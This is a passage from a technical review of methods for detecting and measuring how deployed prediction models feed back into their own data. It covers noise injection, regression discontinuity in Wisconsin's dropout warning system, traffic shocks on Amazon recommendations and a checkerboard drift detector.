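**Random predictions.** If predictions are partly random, people with the same features will sometimes receive different ones, and an analyst can compare their outcomes directly. The analyst can then forecast the effect of a new model as long as its prediction for each person is one that the old model could also have given to someone with the same features. This condition is called output overlap. Noise that a company adds to protect privacy can provide it, and the next section covers noise added on purpose. Randomness can also be unplanned. For example, a student's test score is a noisy measure of ability, so two equally able students may receive different predictions, but the analyst must know how the noise behaves to use this. Mendler-Dünner and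 colleagues note that lenders could hardly assign interest rates at random under current regulation.

**A deployed model more complex than the world.** Let the bank's model be curved, with p = 2x + x². The loss is then

y = 2x + 0.5p = 3x + 0.5x².

If the analyst knows that debt itself has a linear effect, the x² term can only have come from the prediction, and its size shows that the influence is 0.5. In general, this inference requires the outcome to be the sum of a function of x from a known class and a constant multiple of the prediction, and the deployed model to lie outside that class. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call such a model overparameterised.

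This inference depends on knowing which class of functions the direct effect belongs to. If the predictions had no effect and debt acted directly through 3x + 0.5x², the bank would record the same data, and the analyst would wrongly report an influence of 0.5. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because modern models are often more complex than the relation they describe, and because nothing suggests that the influence has the same shape as the direct effect. But developers often choose a flexible model because they expect a complicated relation, and training fits the model to any curves in the data, so the assumption is hard to defend for a model that predicts well.

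A model's predictions may be discrete, as when a bank sorts borrowers into a few risk grades. Borrowers just above and just below a boundary have almost the same features but different grades, so a sudden jump in outcomes there suggests that the grade affects the outcome. This inference requires continuous features that affect the outcome smoothly. The result holds only near the boundary unless the effects of features and grade are additive, in which case the analyst can extend it to everyone.

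Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested all three with the Census data. They added noise with a variance of 1 to the predictions, gave the deployed model squared and product terms, or rounded its output to four values. In each case, the regression that included the predictions was as accurate under the new model as one trained on data from the new deployment. With 200,000 records, even slight noise was enough. They also ran a version with neural networks, in which a network with three hidden units generated the direct effect and α was 0.5. In that version, recorded predictions helped once the deployed network was larger than the one that generated the direct effect. With only 5,000 records, errors grew as the new model's predictions moved away from the old ones, and the researchers recommend changing a model in small steps.

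They also tried data that broke their assumptions. With a certain probability, they replaced an outcome with the prediction, and otherwise they kept its original value, while the analysis wrongly assumed a linear relation. Including the predictions still improved accuracy at almost every strength of influence, on two Census datasets and one of credit scores. The exception was very weak influence, where the regression could treat an ordinary correlation as an effect. This is a serious weakness in a test for influence, because it could produce false alarms when there is little or no influence. The experiments measured accuracy under a new model, not the rate of false alarms, and the influence on outcomes was simulated.

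Spillover changes what the regression estimates. Suppose a person's outcome rises by α times their own prediction and by δ times the average prediction of their neighbours. If neighbours are so alike that they receive the same predictions, the regression estimates α + δ. This is the effect of changing the model for everyone, which is the relevant figure for measuring what a deployment did to the data. An experiment that changed one person's prediction at a time would estimate only α.

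### A risk threshold in Wisconsin schools

A regression discontinuity design applies the idea of a boundary between grades to real records. It compares people just above and just below a cutoff, assuming their outcomes would have been almost the same if the cutoff had not separated them.

For example, Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The system used over 40 features to estimate each middle-school student's probability of graduating from high school on time, and labeled the student low, moderate or high risk. The department advised schools to attend to high-risk students first. If this worked, a high-risk prediction would be self-defeating, because the label would make the student less likely to drop out. The department also trained new models every year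 on the five most recent groups of students with known outcomes, so any effect of the labels would eventually reach the training data.

The system gave each student's score a margin of error, about 0.03 either way for nearly all students, and compared the resulting range with a threshold of 0.785. It labelled a student high risk if the whole range was below the threshold, low risk if the whole range was above it, and moderate risk otherwise. With a margin of 0.03, a student who scored 0.754 was labelled high risk and one who scored 0.756 moderate risk, although the two hardly differed.

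Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, used this jump to estimate the effect of the label. Let Y be 1 if a student graduated on time and 0 otherwise, u the upper value and t the threshold. They kept only students with u within 0.01 of t and fitted

Y = a + τ·1{u < t} + b(u − t)·1{u < t} + c(u − t) + error,

where 1{u < t} is 1 for high-risk students and 0 for the others. The equation draws a separate line on each side of the threshold, and τ is the gap between the lines where they meet it.

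The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points compared with the moderate label, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. The moderate label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points compared with the low-risk label, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. Both estimates are in the direction the department hoped for, but both are compatible with no effect.

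The data cover about 215,000 students, but the estimate uses only the 1,888 who were close to the high-risk cutoff. The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 3.5 points. At the usual 5% significance level, a test would then have 80% power only against effects of about 10 points or more, so the study could easily have missed an effect as large as the one it estimated. A wider window around the cutoff includes more students, but they are less alike. The estimate fell to 2.4 points when Perdomo and colleagues doubled the window and rose to 5.7 when they halved it. The confidence interval still included zero both times.

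The design assumes that, for any given label, the average graduation rate changes smoothly with the score around the cutoff. This assumption would fail if, for example, schools could push particular students across the cutoff. The researchers found no unusual cluster of scores on either side, and students above and below the cutoff had similar attendance, backgrounds and school environments. They included only districts that logged in to the system at least once a year, because predictions could not affect students if nobody read them.

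Even a precise estimate would cover only the label's effect near the cutoff. Schools could also see the score, and a counsellor might give slightly more help the lower a student's score was. Graduation rates would then change smoothly across the cutoff, and the design would not detect this effect of the system.

To look for such effects, Perdomo and colleagues also used predicting from predictions. They trained one model on the students' features and another on the features plus the system's score and label. Both had a squared error of 0.052 on held-out students. Equal accuracy is evidence against an influence only if the predictions vary among students with the same features. Each year's model was deterministic, so such variation came only from retraining between years. The researchers acknowledge that this may not be random enough. Comparing students across years also mixes in anything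 else that changed in the schools.

The system's errors show how little one can infer from accuracy alone. Its scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating. For example, White students with scores around 0.35 graduated at a rate of 80%. Either successful help for at-risk students or a badly calibrated model would produce this pattern. The label's effect at the cutoff is probably no more than about 12 points, so if the effect is similar elsewhere, it cannot explain the 45-point gap.

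### Traffic shocks on Amazon

A recommender often has no single cutoff that analysts can use to estimate its effect, and its suggestions match what people already want. Someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon may click on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. If Amazon counts every such click as an effect of the recommender, it overstates the recommender's influence.

In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) used sudden jumps in traffic to separate clicks caused by recommendations from clicks that would have happened anyway. They had the browsing records of 2.1 million people who had agreed to share them, covering 23.4 million visits to Amazon product pages over nine months. They looked for days when a product received at least five times its usual number of visits, while the number of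 people who reached the recommended products directly, through search or browsing, stayed about the same. They reasoned that the extra visitors had no prior interest in the recommended products, so the recommendations must have caused the extra clicks on them.

Suppose a page normally gets 100 visits a day and 12 clicks on its recommendations. One day it gets 1,100 visits and 42 clicks. The 1,000 extra visits brought 30 extra clicks, so the causal click rate is

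ρ = change in clicks / change in visits = 30/1,000 = 3%.

At this rate, the recommendations cause 100 × 3% = 3 of the 12 clicks on an ordinary day. The other nine would have happened in some other way.

The real figures were similar. The records contained 4,774 shocks to 4,126 products, and 4,314 of the shocks passed the test for steady direct traffic. The causal click rate was about 3%, and the recommendations caused only about a quarter of the observed clicks. Sharma and colleagues regard that share as an upper bound, partly because people would probably search more if Amazon removed all its recommendations at once.

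The shock is a statistical instrument, meaning that it is assumed to affect clicks only by changing how many people see the recommendation. This assumption is the most open to doubt. When the writer George Saunders appeared on television to promote a new book, viewers may also have become interested in his older books, which the new book's page would have recommended. The check on direct traffic is meant to exclude such cases, but it can't be perfectly strict. The researchers allowed direct visits to vary by up to 30% of the size of the shock, because a stricter limit left mostly products that hardly anyone visited, which biases the estimate downwards.

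The result applies to people who arrive during a shock, who differed somewhat from ordinary visitors. Shocks were also more common for popular products and e-books. Leaving out the holiday season made no significant difference.

If a quarter of all recommendation clicks on Amazon were causal, recommendations would account for roughly 8% of the site's traffic, instead of the 30% that a simple count suggests. Belluf, Xavier and Giglio (2012) randomly assigned 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site to see recommendations or not, and found that recommendations raised page views per user by 5 to 9%. This result gives the 8% figure some support, although the two sites may differ in many ways.

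The Amazon result means that exposure is a poor measure of influence in production data. Even if 30% of the visits in a click log came through recommendations, most of them might have happened without the model. However, the method measures only the immediate effect on page views. If years of recommendations had slowly changed what people want, their direct searches would have changed too, and Sharma and colleagues would have counted those searches as ordinary demand.

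### Learning from repeated interactions

Influence that builds up over time calls for a method that follows the same people from one period to the next. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, proposed one that works even if the platform's actions are deterministic. Let xₜ be what a user watches in week t and uₜ what the platform recommends. They assume that

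xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + g(uₜ₋₁) + ξₜ

uₜ = h(xₜ) + r(uₜ₋₁),

where ξₜ is a random outside shock, such as a rise in the price of Bitcoin that sends people to videos about cryptocurrency. They want to know how much average viewing would change if the platform recommended u′ instead of u. In this model the answer is g(u′) − g(u), which they call the steerability of consumption.

An example with made-up numbers shows where the information comes from. Suppose the platform recommends one cooking video for each hour a user spent watching them this week, plus half the number it recommended last week. Two users both watched 10 hours this week, but last week one received 20 recommendations and the other 4, so they now get 20 and 12. If users like the first watch 1.6 hours more next week, on average, than users like the second, each of the 8 extra recommendations adds 0.2 hours.

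The comparison needs outside shocks in two successive weeks. The first makes the users' viewing differ, so they receive different recommendations. The second brings their viewing back to the same level while the platform still partly repeats its old recommendations. Cheng and colleagues prove that two such shocks are enough if the platform responds to them strongly enough, and that one is generally not enough. In the example, the method would fail if recommendations depended only on the current week's viewing, because both users would receive the same 10 recommendations.

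The method also assumes that users' viewing depends on the past only as far back as the equations allow. If a habit from two weeks ago directly affects what the first user watches next week, the analyst will mistake the habit's effect for an effect of the recommendations. Cheng and colleagues suggest including long-term habits in x, for example as the share of a user's clicks that went to each category. This makes the assumption more plausible, but the analyst can then compare only users with the same habits, whose recommendations differ less.

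Intrinsic drift can cause a similar error. The basic model treats the shocks in different weeks as independent. Cheng and colleagues say they can relax this condition, but some limit on lasting trends has to remain. If interest in cooking rises for a month, users who join the trend early will receive more recommendations and also watch more in later weeks, even if the recommendations have no effect. An analyst could avoid the error by measuring the trend and including it in x, but would first have to know that the trend exists.

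## Adding small random noise to predictions

Recorded predictions can show whether a model influenced its data only if similar cases happened to receive different predictions. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposed creating this variation on purpose. The organisation adds a small random number to each prediction before anyone uses it, records that number, and later checks whether the data correlates with it.

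The idea came from a problem in search advertising, which the researchers describe in a reply included with the reviews of *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, a paper published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. An advertising team had a classifier that scored search queries and ads for "shoppiness". Other teams wanted to use its scores, for example to display seller ratings next to shoppy ads. If the ratings attract clicks and the classifier uses the click rate as a feature, it will score these ads as even shoppier next time. The team had human labels only from the time of training, so it could not check whether later scores were still right. The team's worry about such feedback loops had already delayed some collaborations.

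If a team knew every way its model's scores could affect its data, it could detect feedback by temporarily switching off those routes and comparing the data with and without them. In a company where many classifiers use each other's output, nobody can list all the routes in advance, so Wager and colleagues wanted a test that doesn't require such a list.

### Defining feedback

Let ŷₜ be the model's prediction for an item in period t. Let ŷₜ₊₁[p] be its prediction for the same item in the next period if the organisation publishes p now, and ŷₜ₊₁[∅] its next prediction if the organisation publishes nothing. Wager and colleagues define feedback as

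feedback = ŷₜ₊₁[ŷₜ] − ŷₜ₊₁[∅].

If an ad's next score is 2.3 but would have been 2.0 had nobody seen its current score, the feedback is the difference between the two, 0.3. Unlike the distribution map of Perdomo and colleagues, this definition includes the case without deployment. But nobody can observe both scores for the same item in the same period.

To estimate the difference, Wager and colleagues assume that feedback is additive:

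ŷₜ₊₁[p] = ŷₜ₊₁[∅] + f(p).

The feedback function f is the same for every item and depends only on the published prediction. In the simplest case it is linear, f(p) = bp. For example, suppose the model computes a weighted sum of features with fixed weights w, and publishing p shifts the features by pγ, where γ lists the shift in each feature per unit of p. Then b = w·γ, the combined effect of all the feature shifts on the model's output per unit of p.

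An analyst can't find b by comparing current predictions with later ones, because an ad that scores high this week will usually score high next week with or without feedback.

### Regressing on the noise

Instead of ŷₜ, the organisation publishes ŷₜ + ν. It draws ν independently for each item from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. With linear feedback, the next prediction is

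ŷₜ₊₁ = u + bν,

where u is what the next prediction would have been without the noise. It includes trends, chance events and the feedback from ŷₜ itself. Because a random number generator produced ν, it is independent of u, so

Cov(ŷₜ₊₁, ν) = Cov(u, ν) + b·Var(ν) = bσ².

Dividing by σ² gives b. The estimate b̂ is therefore the slope from an ordinary regression of the next predictions on the noise:

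b̂ = Cov(ŷₜ₊₁, ν) / Var(ν), computed from the n recorded items.

In a finite sample, u and ν will be slightly correlated by chance. If s is the standard deviation of u, the sample covariance between the two varies around zero with a standard deviation of about sσ/√n. Dividing this by σ² gives the standard error of the slope:

SE(b̂) = s / (σ√n).

This formula assumes that the values of u are independent across items. The natural variation s makes the estimate less precise, and more noise or more items make it more precise.

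The sample size needed for a test follows from the standard error. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects "no feedback" when b̂ is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the true slope must be about 0.84 standard errors beyond that limit, or 2.8 in total, which requires

n = (2.8s / (bσ))².

Consider the first retailer from the earlier example after retraining has brought both its prediction and its customers' average spending to 20 euros. The retailer adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 euro to each customer's prediction, so about 95% of customers get a prediction between 18 and 22 euros, and it advertises to each accordingly. It then regresses spending, instead of the next prediction, on the noise, which works in the same way. The true slope is 0.5 and individual spending has a standard deviation of 5 euros, so

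n = (2.8 × 5 / (0.5 × 1))² = 28² = 784.

About 784 customers are enough. If the retailer halves the noise to 0.5 euros, it needs four times as many, or 3,136.

At the second retailer, where spending rose because a recession had ended, the slope would be zero, since the recovery was unrelated to the random numbers assigned to customers. Intrinsic drift can produce any sequence of distributions, but not a correlation with random numbers that only the retailer knows.

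The shape of the noise also affects precision. If the harm depends only on the largest change to any prediction, Wager and colleagues suggest adding either +ε or −ε with equal probability. This gives a variance of ε², whereas noise spread evenly between −ε and +ε has a variance of ε²/3 and would need three times as many items for the same precision. They used normally distributed noise in their own experiments.

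### Conditioning on the current prediction

The simple regression treats all variation in the next predictions as noise, although much of it is predictable. A query that looks strongly commercial this week will probably look that way next week. Wager and colleagues therefore subtract μ(ŷₜ), the average next prediction among items whose current prediction is ŷₜ, and regress the remainder on ν.

This leaves the slope unchanged, because ν is independent of ŷₜ, but reduces the variation that obscures it. In the standard error, s becomes the standard deviation of the next predictions among items with the same current prediction. Suppose s was 5 and the current predictions explain 16 of the variance of 25. The remaining variance is 9, so s falls to 3. With a slope of 0.5 and a noise standard deviation of 1, the test then needs (2.8 × 3/0.5)² ≈ 282 items instead of 784. The retailer would gain nothing,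 because it predicts the same amount for everyone.

In practice the analyst has to estimate μ by regressing the next predictions on the current ones. This is an ordinary smoothing problem and usually easier than estimating the feedback.

### Feedback that is not linear

Real feedback may have curves and jumps. If a team adds seller ratings only to ads above a certain score, feedback jumps at that score. A linear regression can miss even strong feedback. For example, if f(p) = p² and the predictions are spread symmetrically around zero, the average slope is zero because feedback falls as p increases when p is negative and rises when p is positive.

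To estimate a general f, Wager and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. They publish ŷₜ + ν and record the current prediction, the noise and the next prediction for each item.

2. They regress the next predictions on the current ones to estimate μ. At a current prediction of y, μ(y) is the sum of the average next prediction without feedback and f̄(y), the average of f(y + ν) over all values the noise could have taken.

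3. They subtract μ(ŷₜ) from each next prediction. The trend cancels, which leaves

   ŷₜ₊₁ − μ(ŷₜ) = f(ŷₜ + ν) − f̄(ŷₜ) + η,

   where η is natural variation unrelated to the noise.

4. They write f as a weighted sum of simple functions chosen in advance, such as the pieces of a smooth curve plus a jump. For each of these functions, they compute its value at the published prediction minus its average over the noise. An ordinary least-squares regression on these differences then gives the weights.

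To illustrate the last step, suppose the simple function is 0 below zero and 1 above it, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. An item with a current prediction of −0.05 has a 31% chance of ending up above zero. If it does, the difference is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69, and otherwise it is −0.31. The regression in effect compares items that the noise pushed above zero with similar items that it didn't. This resembles the comparison around the Wisconsin risk threshold, except that chance determines which items cross. An item at −2 will almost never cross, so it contributes almost nothing to the estimate of the jump. If few items lie near a cutoff, even a large dataset may contain little information about the jump there.

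Taking differences also removes any constant. If publishing a prediction raises every next prediction by 3, whatever the prediction was, f(ŷₜ + ν) and f̄(ŷₜ) both contain the 3, so it cancels. The intercept of f is therefore unidentifiable. Wager and colleagues set it so that the average fitted feedback is zero, a choice they call rather arbitrary.

The regression shows how the data respond when predictions change, but not how they respond to the presence of a model. This is a serious limit for someone who wants to know what the data would have looked like without the model. At the retailer, a slope of 0.5 and a prediction of 20 imply that the model adds 10 euros to average spending only if a prediction of zero has the same effect as no prediction. If the launch of the system had also drawn attention to the shop and raised everyone's spending by 3 euros, adding noise to the predictions would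 not reveal that increase.

### The pilot study

Wager and colleagues tested the method on a logistic regression classifier in use at a search engine. Engineers were about to connect the classifier more closely with other predictive systems, and the researchers wanted an early warning of harmful feedback loops. For the test, they added artificial feedback to historical data from log files and did not look for feedback in the live system.

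The dataset had about 100,000 points. They used half to fit the classifier and half to simulate feedback over five periods. About half a dozen rules produced the feedback. Each rule raised a particular feature by a random amount in the next period if that feature was high and the published prediction was above zero. In every period they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the predictions. The predictions were in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where a shift of 0.1 moves a probability from 50% to about 52.5%.

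The rules broke the additive assumption because their effect depended on an item's features as well as its prediction. No single function f could describe them exactly, so the researchers compared their estimate with the best additive approximation, which they could compute because they knew the data before they added feedback. The estimate was imperfect but recovered the general shape, including a jump at zero. They had reason to expect a jump there and had included one in their set of simple functions, so the pilot doesn't show whether the method would find a jump in an unknown place.

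One reviewer objected that readers cannot judge whether noise of 0.1 is large or small, because the paper does not say how much the predictions naturally vary. The researchers replied that their company had refused to release more details, because spammers could exploit them.

Wager and colleagues also ran separate simulations, which are easier to judge. Each had 100,000 pairs of old and new predictions, with a natural standard deviation of 0.5 and added noise of 0.25, again in log-odds. They tried six feedback functions, including one with no feedback, and report that the method fitted all six accurately. The estimates were better at low predicted probabilities, where most of the data lay. The feedback in these simulations was additive by construction, so the results show how the method performs when its main assumption holds.

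### Influence the regression can miss

The method can be used without knowing how predictions affect the data. If the next prediction depends on the noise, the earlier prediction must have influenced it somehow, whether through another team's software, a change in prices or the behaviour of users. Detecting feedback doesn't require the additive assumption, because without feedback the noise would be unrelated to later data. Measuring feedback does require it. If ads respond strongly in one country and weakly in another, a single f gives an average that may fit neither. Wager and colleagues suggest letting f depend on other variables, such as region.

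This method detects a model's influence on the data only if that influence comes through the noisy predictions. In *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale*, Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager (2015) therefore give other teams only the noisy predictions and keep the original ones secret. A team with access to the originals could use them to change the data without creating any correlation with the noise, ν.

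Influence can also take longer than one period to appear. Chamandy and colleagues assume that, given the latest prediction, earlier ones have no further effect. If a seller rating changes shoppers' habits only after a month, a regression on the following week's predictions will miss the change. An analyst could regress later predictions on the same noise, but would have to wait for the data, and the natural variation may grow by then.

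Retraining causes a different problem because the method assumes the model's weights are fixed. The retailer fits a new model every week, and that model predicts the same average for every customer. If the retailer regressed next week's predictions on the noise, the slope would be zero, even though spending responds to the noise with a slope of 0.5. With 784 customers, the noise typically averages about 0.04 euros above or below zero, which changes next week's prediction by about 0.02 euros. This change is the same for every customer, so it doesn't vary with each customer's own noise.

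Retraining generally spreads an influence to all items at once, so the regression can miss it because it compares items within a period. Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, describes the same difficulty in experiments that compare two algorithms. Suppose a video platform ranks videos by predicted viewing time and the predicted chance that a user will finish them. For half of its users, it gives more weight to viewing time, so they see more long videos. If the platform retrains on everyone's data, the new predictions also change what the other half sees. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) uses the term "symbiosis bias" for the resulting error in the comparison.

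Si's remedy is to estimate the probability that each record came from each group, then use these probabilities as weights in training. Each group's model can then learn from data that resemble what its own algorithm would have produced. This helps when an organisation compares two versions of a system, but not in a regression where every item has its own noise and all items share one model.

*Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2019) overcomes a similar limit in markets. A ride-sharing platform could raise or lower each driver's pay by a small random amount and regress the driver's decision to work on that amount. The slope measures how drivers respond to pay when the total number of drivers stays the same. If the platform raised everyone's pay, more drivers would work and each would get fewer rides, which would make the work less attractive to some of them. The paper accounts for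 this feedback with a model of how the total number of drivers affects each driver's expected rides. The method requires that drivers affect each other only through a few totals that the platform can measure. A similar calculation might be possible for retraining if an analyst knew how a shift in the training data changes the model's weights.

### What the noise costs

Adding noise makes the published predictions less accurate. At the retailer, noise with a standard deviation of 1 euro raises the mean squared error from 25 to 25.25. The increase is less than the noise variance of 1 because spending shifts by half the noise added to the prediction. In a medical system, even a small random change could move some patients across a treatment threshold.

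Large systems can use less noise. Since the standard error is s/(σ√n), a hundred times as many items give the same precision with a tenth of the noise. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) applies the same principle to pricing experiments, where the random price changes shrink as the sample grows. It notes that larger changes would harm a platform's customer experience too much.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) reports the effect of random noise in a live test on the search engine Bing. For each results page, the researchers multiplied the minimum score that an ad needed to appear in the main column by a random number. The multipliers had a mean of 1, and 95% of them lay between 0.52 and 1.74. The test collected data on 22 million pages over five weeks. The test pages showed slightly more ads in the main column than pages without added noise. This difference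 was statistically significant, but clicks and revenue did not differ significantly.

The researchers also used the noisy data to predict what would happen if they lowered the minimum scores by about 18%. The prediction closely matched the results on a separate set of pages where they did so. But they assigned the noise to individual page views, regardless of who was searching, and studied only effects before users or advertisers could react. The experiment supports the claim that a large system can tolerate noise, but it did not test for feedback on later predictions.

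Engineers at Google have also used randomisation in live prediction systems. *Causality in machine learning* (Muralidharan, Cardin and colleagues, 2017) discusses how to estimate the effect of displaying a news story prominently. One option is to add noise to each story's quality score before the system selects stories. This produces realistic changes, mostly among stories near the cutoff, but many selections can change at once, so the effect of each is hard to isolate. Another option is to randomise the decision itself, for example by not recommending a story that the system had selected. The engineers often chose simpler, more artificial randomisation because its results were easier to interpret, and they found good agreement when they checked it against more realistic randomisation. They aimed to predict the effects of decisions more accurately, so this work also does not test the feedback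 regression in a live system.

### Removing the estimated feedback

Once an organisation has estimated the feedback, it can try to subtract it. Chamandy and colleagues consider a classifier that predicts whether a search query has commercial intent, using the expected cost of a click on its ads as a feature. If the advertising system looks for more ads whenever the classifier gives a query a high score, more advertisers compete and clicks become more expensive. The classifier then scores the query even higher. With linear feedback, the corrected next prediction is

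ŷₜ₊₁ − b̂(ŷₜ + ν).

For the retailer, the same correction subtracts half of each customer's published prediction from their spending. A customer with a published prediction of 21 euros who then spent 22 would have a corrected value of 22 − 0.5 × 21 = 11.5 euros. The corrected values average 10 euros, which is what customers spent on average before the retailer had a model. This again assumes that the model has no constant effect, because the correction cannot remove an intercept that the regression did not identify.

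Correction is worthwhile only if the noise and the errors in b̂ do less harm than the feedback. Wager and colleagues compare the expected squared errors in the linear case:

- without correction: b²E[ŷ²]
- with correction: Var(b̂)E[ŷ²] + σ².

For the retailer, the uncorrected error is 0.25 × 400 = 100. With 784 customers and a noise deviation of 1, the corrected error is about 13.8. A noise deviation of 2 reduces it to about 7.2, but a deviation of 4 raises it to 16.8 because the noise then adds more error than the better estimate removes.

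Chamandy and colleagues found the same trade-off when they simulated 100,000 items over 52 weeks without retraining. Each published prediction raised the item's feature the next week by 0.3 times the predicted value. They re-estimated this effect every week and subtracted it before making the next prediction. Without correction, feedback caused a relative error that settled at a constant level. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the early predictions were about as bad as uncorrected ones, and the error then fell quickly but unsteadily. A standard deviation of 0.7 worked well. At 1.3, the early predictions were poor, and the later ones were not stable enough to make up for it.

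The simulation used a linear model with linear feedback, which Chamandy and colleagues consider unlikely in reality. If the feedback is not linear, subtracting a straight line may remove too much from some predictions and too little from others. Wager and colleagues leave the effects of such errors to further research and mention a simpler alternative: finding the cause of the feedback and removing the loop. The regression can show that a loop exists, but finding the team or system responsible requires a separate investigation.

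## Assigning predictions at random

The noise regression suits numerical predictions. A small amount of noise can't be added to a label such as "fraud" or "not fraud", so a test for this kind of classifier has to replace some of its predictions. Two tests from researchers at Utrecht University do this, one to detect changes in which cases arrive and the other to detect changes in what happens to them.

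### The checkerboard detector

Gower-Winter and colleagues designed CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection (CB-PDD) for data streams in which a prediction makes similar cases more or less common. For two classes, it works as follows.

1. The analyst picks one feature and cuts its range into bands of width f. Neighbouring bands get opposite predictions. If the feature runs from −1 to 1 and f is 1, every case above zero gets the prediction "class 1" and every case below zero gets "class 0".

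2. After τ cases, which make up one trial, the bands swap predictions. Plotted against time, the pattern looks like a checkerboard.

3. For each trial, the analyst takes the first w cases and the last w cases. Among the class 1 predictions in each window, some share is correct. The analyst computes

   a = (share correct in the last window) − (share correct in the first window),

   and does the same for the class 0 predictions.

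4. When the stream ends, a Mann–Whitney test, which compares two samples by rank, checks the values of a from all trials against the matching changes in the share of wrong predictions. A p-value below 0.01 raises an alarm for that class.

Suppose feedback is self-fulfilling, so that correct predictions attract more cases of the same kind. In the first trial, only class 1 cases multiply above zero, so the share of correct predictions there might rise from 50% to 60%. After the swap, only 40% of the predictions there are correct at first, but the share rises again because class 0 cases now multiply. If class 1 were becoming more common above zero for an outside reason, the share would rise in the first trial and fall in the second.

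The researchers tested the detector on simulated streams like those they used for ADWIN and DDM, with 100,000 cases per stream and 50 streams per setting. By default, each trial had 1,000 cases and each window had 100, so each stream had 100 trials.

Detection depended mostly on the feedback strength σ, the weight that a cluster gains from each triggering prediction. The 200 clusters started with a combined weight of about 100. If half the predictions in a trial trigger feedback, σ = 0.1 adds 50 to this weight, while σ = 0.0001 adds 0.05, which is far too little to see in two windows of 100 cases. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested trials of 250 to 10,000 cases, and detection improved with length at every strength because feedback had more time to build up.

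They also tested self-defeating feedback and streams in which only one class responded to predictions. These streams had fewer, wider clusters, and the detector raised an alarm at the following rates.

| Feedback strength σ | Self-defeating feedback | Feedback in one class only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

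The width of the bands matters when a prediction attracts cases that differ somewhat from the original. A new case may then fall in the next band and get the opposite prediction, which stops the feedback. Narrow bands lowered detection in such streams for all but the strongest feedback, so Gower-Winter and colleagues recommend making f as large as possible.

### Too many false alarms

The first row of the table has no feedback, so every alarm in it is false. Across all experiments, the false-alarm rate was between 0 and 20%, which Gower-Winter and colleagues consider low. But they had set the test to a 1% level. At that level, 50 streams should produce about one false alarm in every two experiments, and ten in a single experiment (20%) would be almost impossible.

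There is a likely explanation in the pseudocode that Gower-Winter and colleagues published. Every prediction is either correct or wrong, so when the share of correct predictions changes by a, the share of wrong ones changes by −a. The second sample is therefore the first with its signs reversed, whereas the Mann–Whitney test assumes two independent samples. If the values of a average slightly above zero by chance, the second sample averages equally far below, and the gap between the two averages is twice the original error. The standard deviation of this gap is √2 times what the test assumes. The nominal limit of 2.58 standard errors is therefore effectively 2.58/√2 = 1.82, which chance alone exceeds about 7% of the time. With two classes, where an alarm for either counts as a detection, the rate is about 13%.

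A Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the values of a alone would avoid the problem, because it checks whether a single sample is centred on zero. It would also detect feedback less often, so some of the reported detection rates for weak feedback are probably too high.

### Drift from outside

To test the detector against intrinsic drift, the researchers moved the clusters during the stream. In one set of experiments, all clusters jumped to random new positions. False alarms stayed in the usual range when there was no feedback. With feedback, detection declined a little as jumps became more frequent, then fell sharply once they came more than once every 1,000 cases, the length of a trial. In the other set, the clusters moved slowly and sometimes changed speed and direction, which had little effect in the main experiments.

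Gower-Winter and colleagues warn that the second result is too optimistic, because the detector can fail when a cluster drifts from one band into the next before a trial ends. The share of correct predictions then changes in both bands, and the detector registers the change as feedback. The drift can also cancel the effect of real feedback. Short trials reduce this risk but give feedback less time to accumulate, and an analyst who doesn't know how fast the outside world is changing can't be sure which trial length is a good compromise.

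The detector assigns predictions on a fixed schedule, not at random, so a regular cycle in the data could also cause false alarms. If each trial lasts one day, from morning to night, and fraud is always more common at night, the share of correct "fraud" predictions rises in every trial and the share of correct "not fraud" predictions falls, whichever band gets which label. Both classes could then raise an alarm even though the predictions have no effect. Varying the length of the trials at random would break the link with the time of day.

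### Rare classes

Gower-Winter and colleagues also built streams from three real datasets and added artificial feedback. They made each row its own cluster so that popular rows could appear repeatedly. On the drinking water and loan data, detection was nearly perfect for all but the weakest feedback. On the third dataset, which had 284,807 credit card transactions, 0.172% of them fraudulent, the detector failed for both classes at every feedback strength.

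This happens because a window of 100 transactions contains 0.17 frauds on average, so in most trials neither window contains any. In those trials, the share of correct "fraud" predictions is zero at both the start and the end, and the share of correct "not fraud" predictions is 100% both times. Windows would need thousands of transactions to contain more than a few frauds. This is a serious limitation because fraud and spam are among the areas where people most plausibly adapt to a detector.

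### When the deployed model takes over

Few organisations would use a checkerboard to make every prediction, so Gower-Winter and colleagues let a deployed classifier handle a random share of the cases. A classifier that predicted at random could handle up to 75% of cases before detection dropped significantly. With the threshold classifier, which always predicts class 1 above zero, detection fell from 100% to 58% when the classifier handled a quarter of the cases. When it handled half, detection was 4%, no better than the false-alarm rate.

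The checkerboard gets fewer cases in both experiments, which weakens the feedback it creates. The threshold classifier also creates feedback. Class 1 clusters above zero keep gaining weight until the stream is saturated, with almost every case there belonging to class 1. Above zero, nearly all the checkerboard's predictions of class 0 are then wrong throughout the trial, and nearly all its predictions of class 1 are right. The detector looks for changes within a trial and finds none, even though the classifier has produced most of the distribution.

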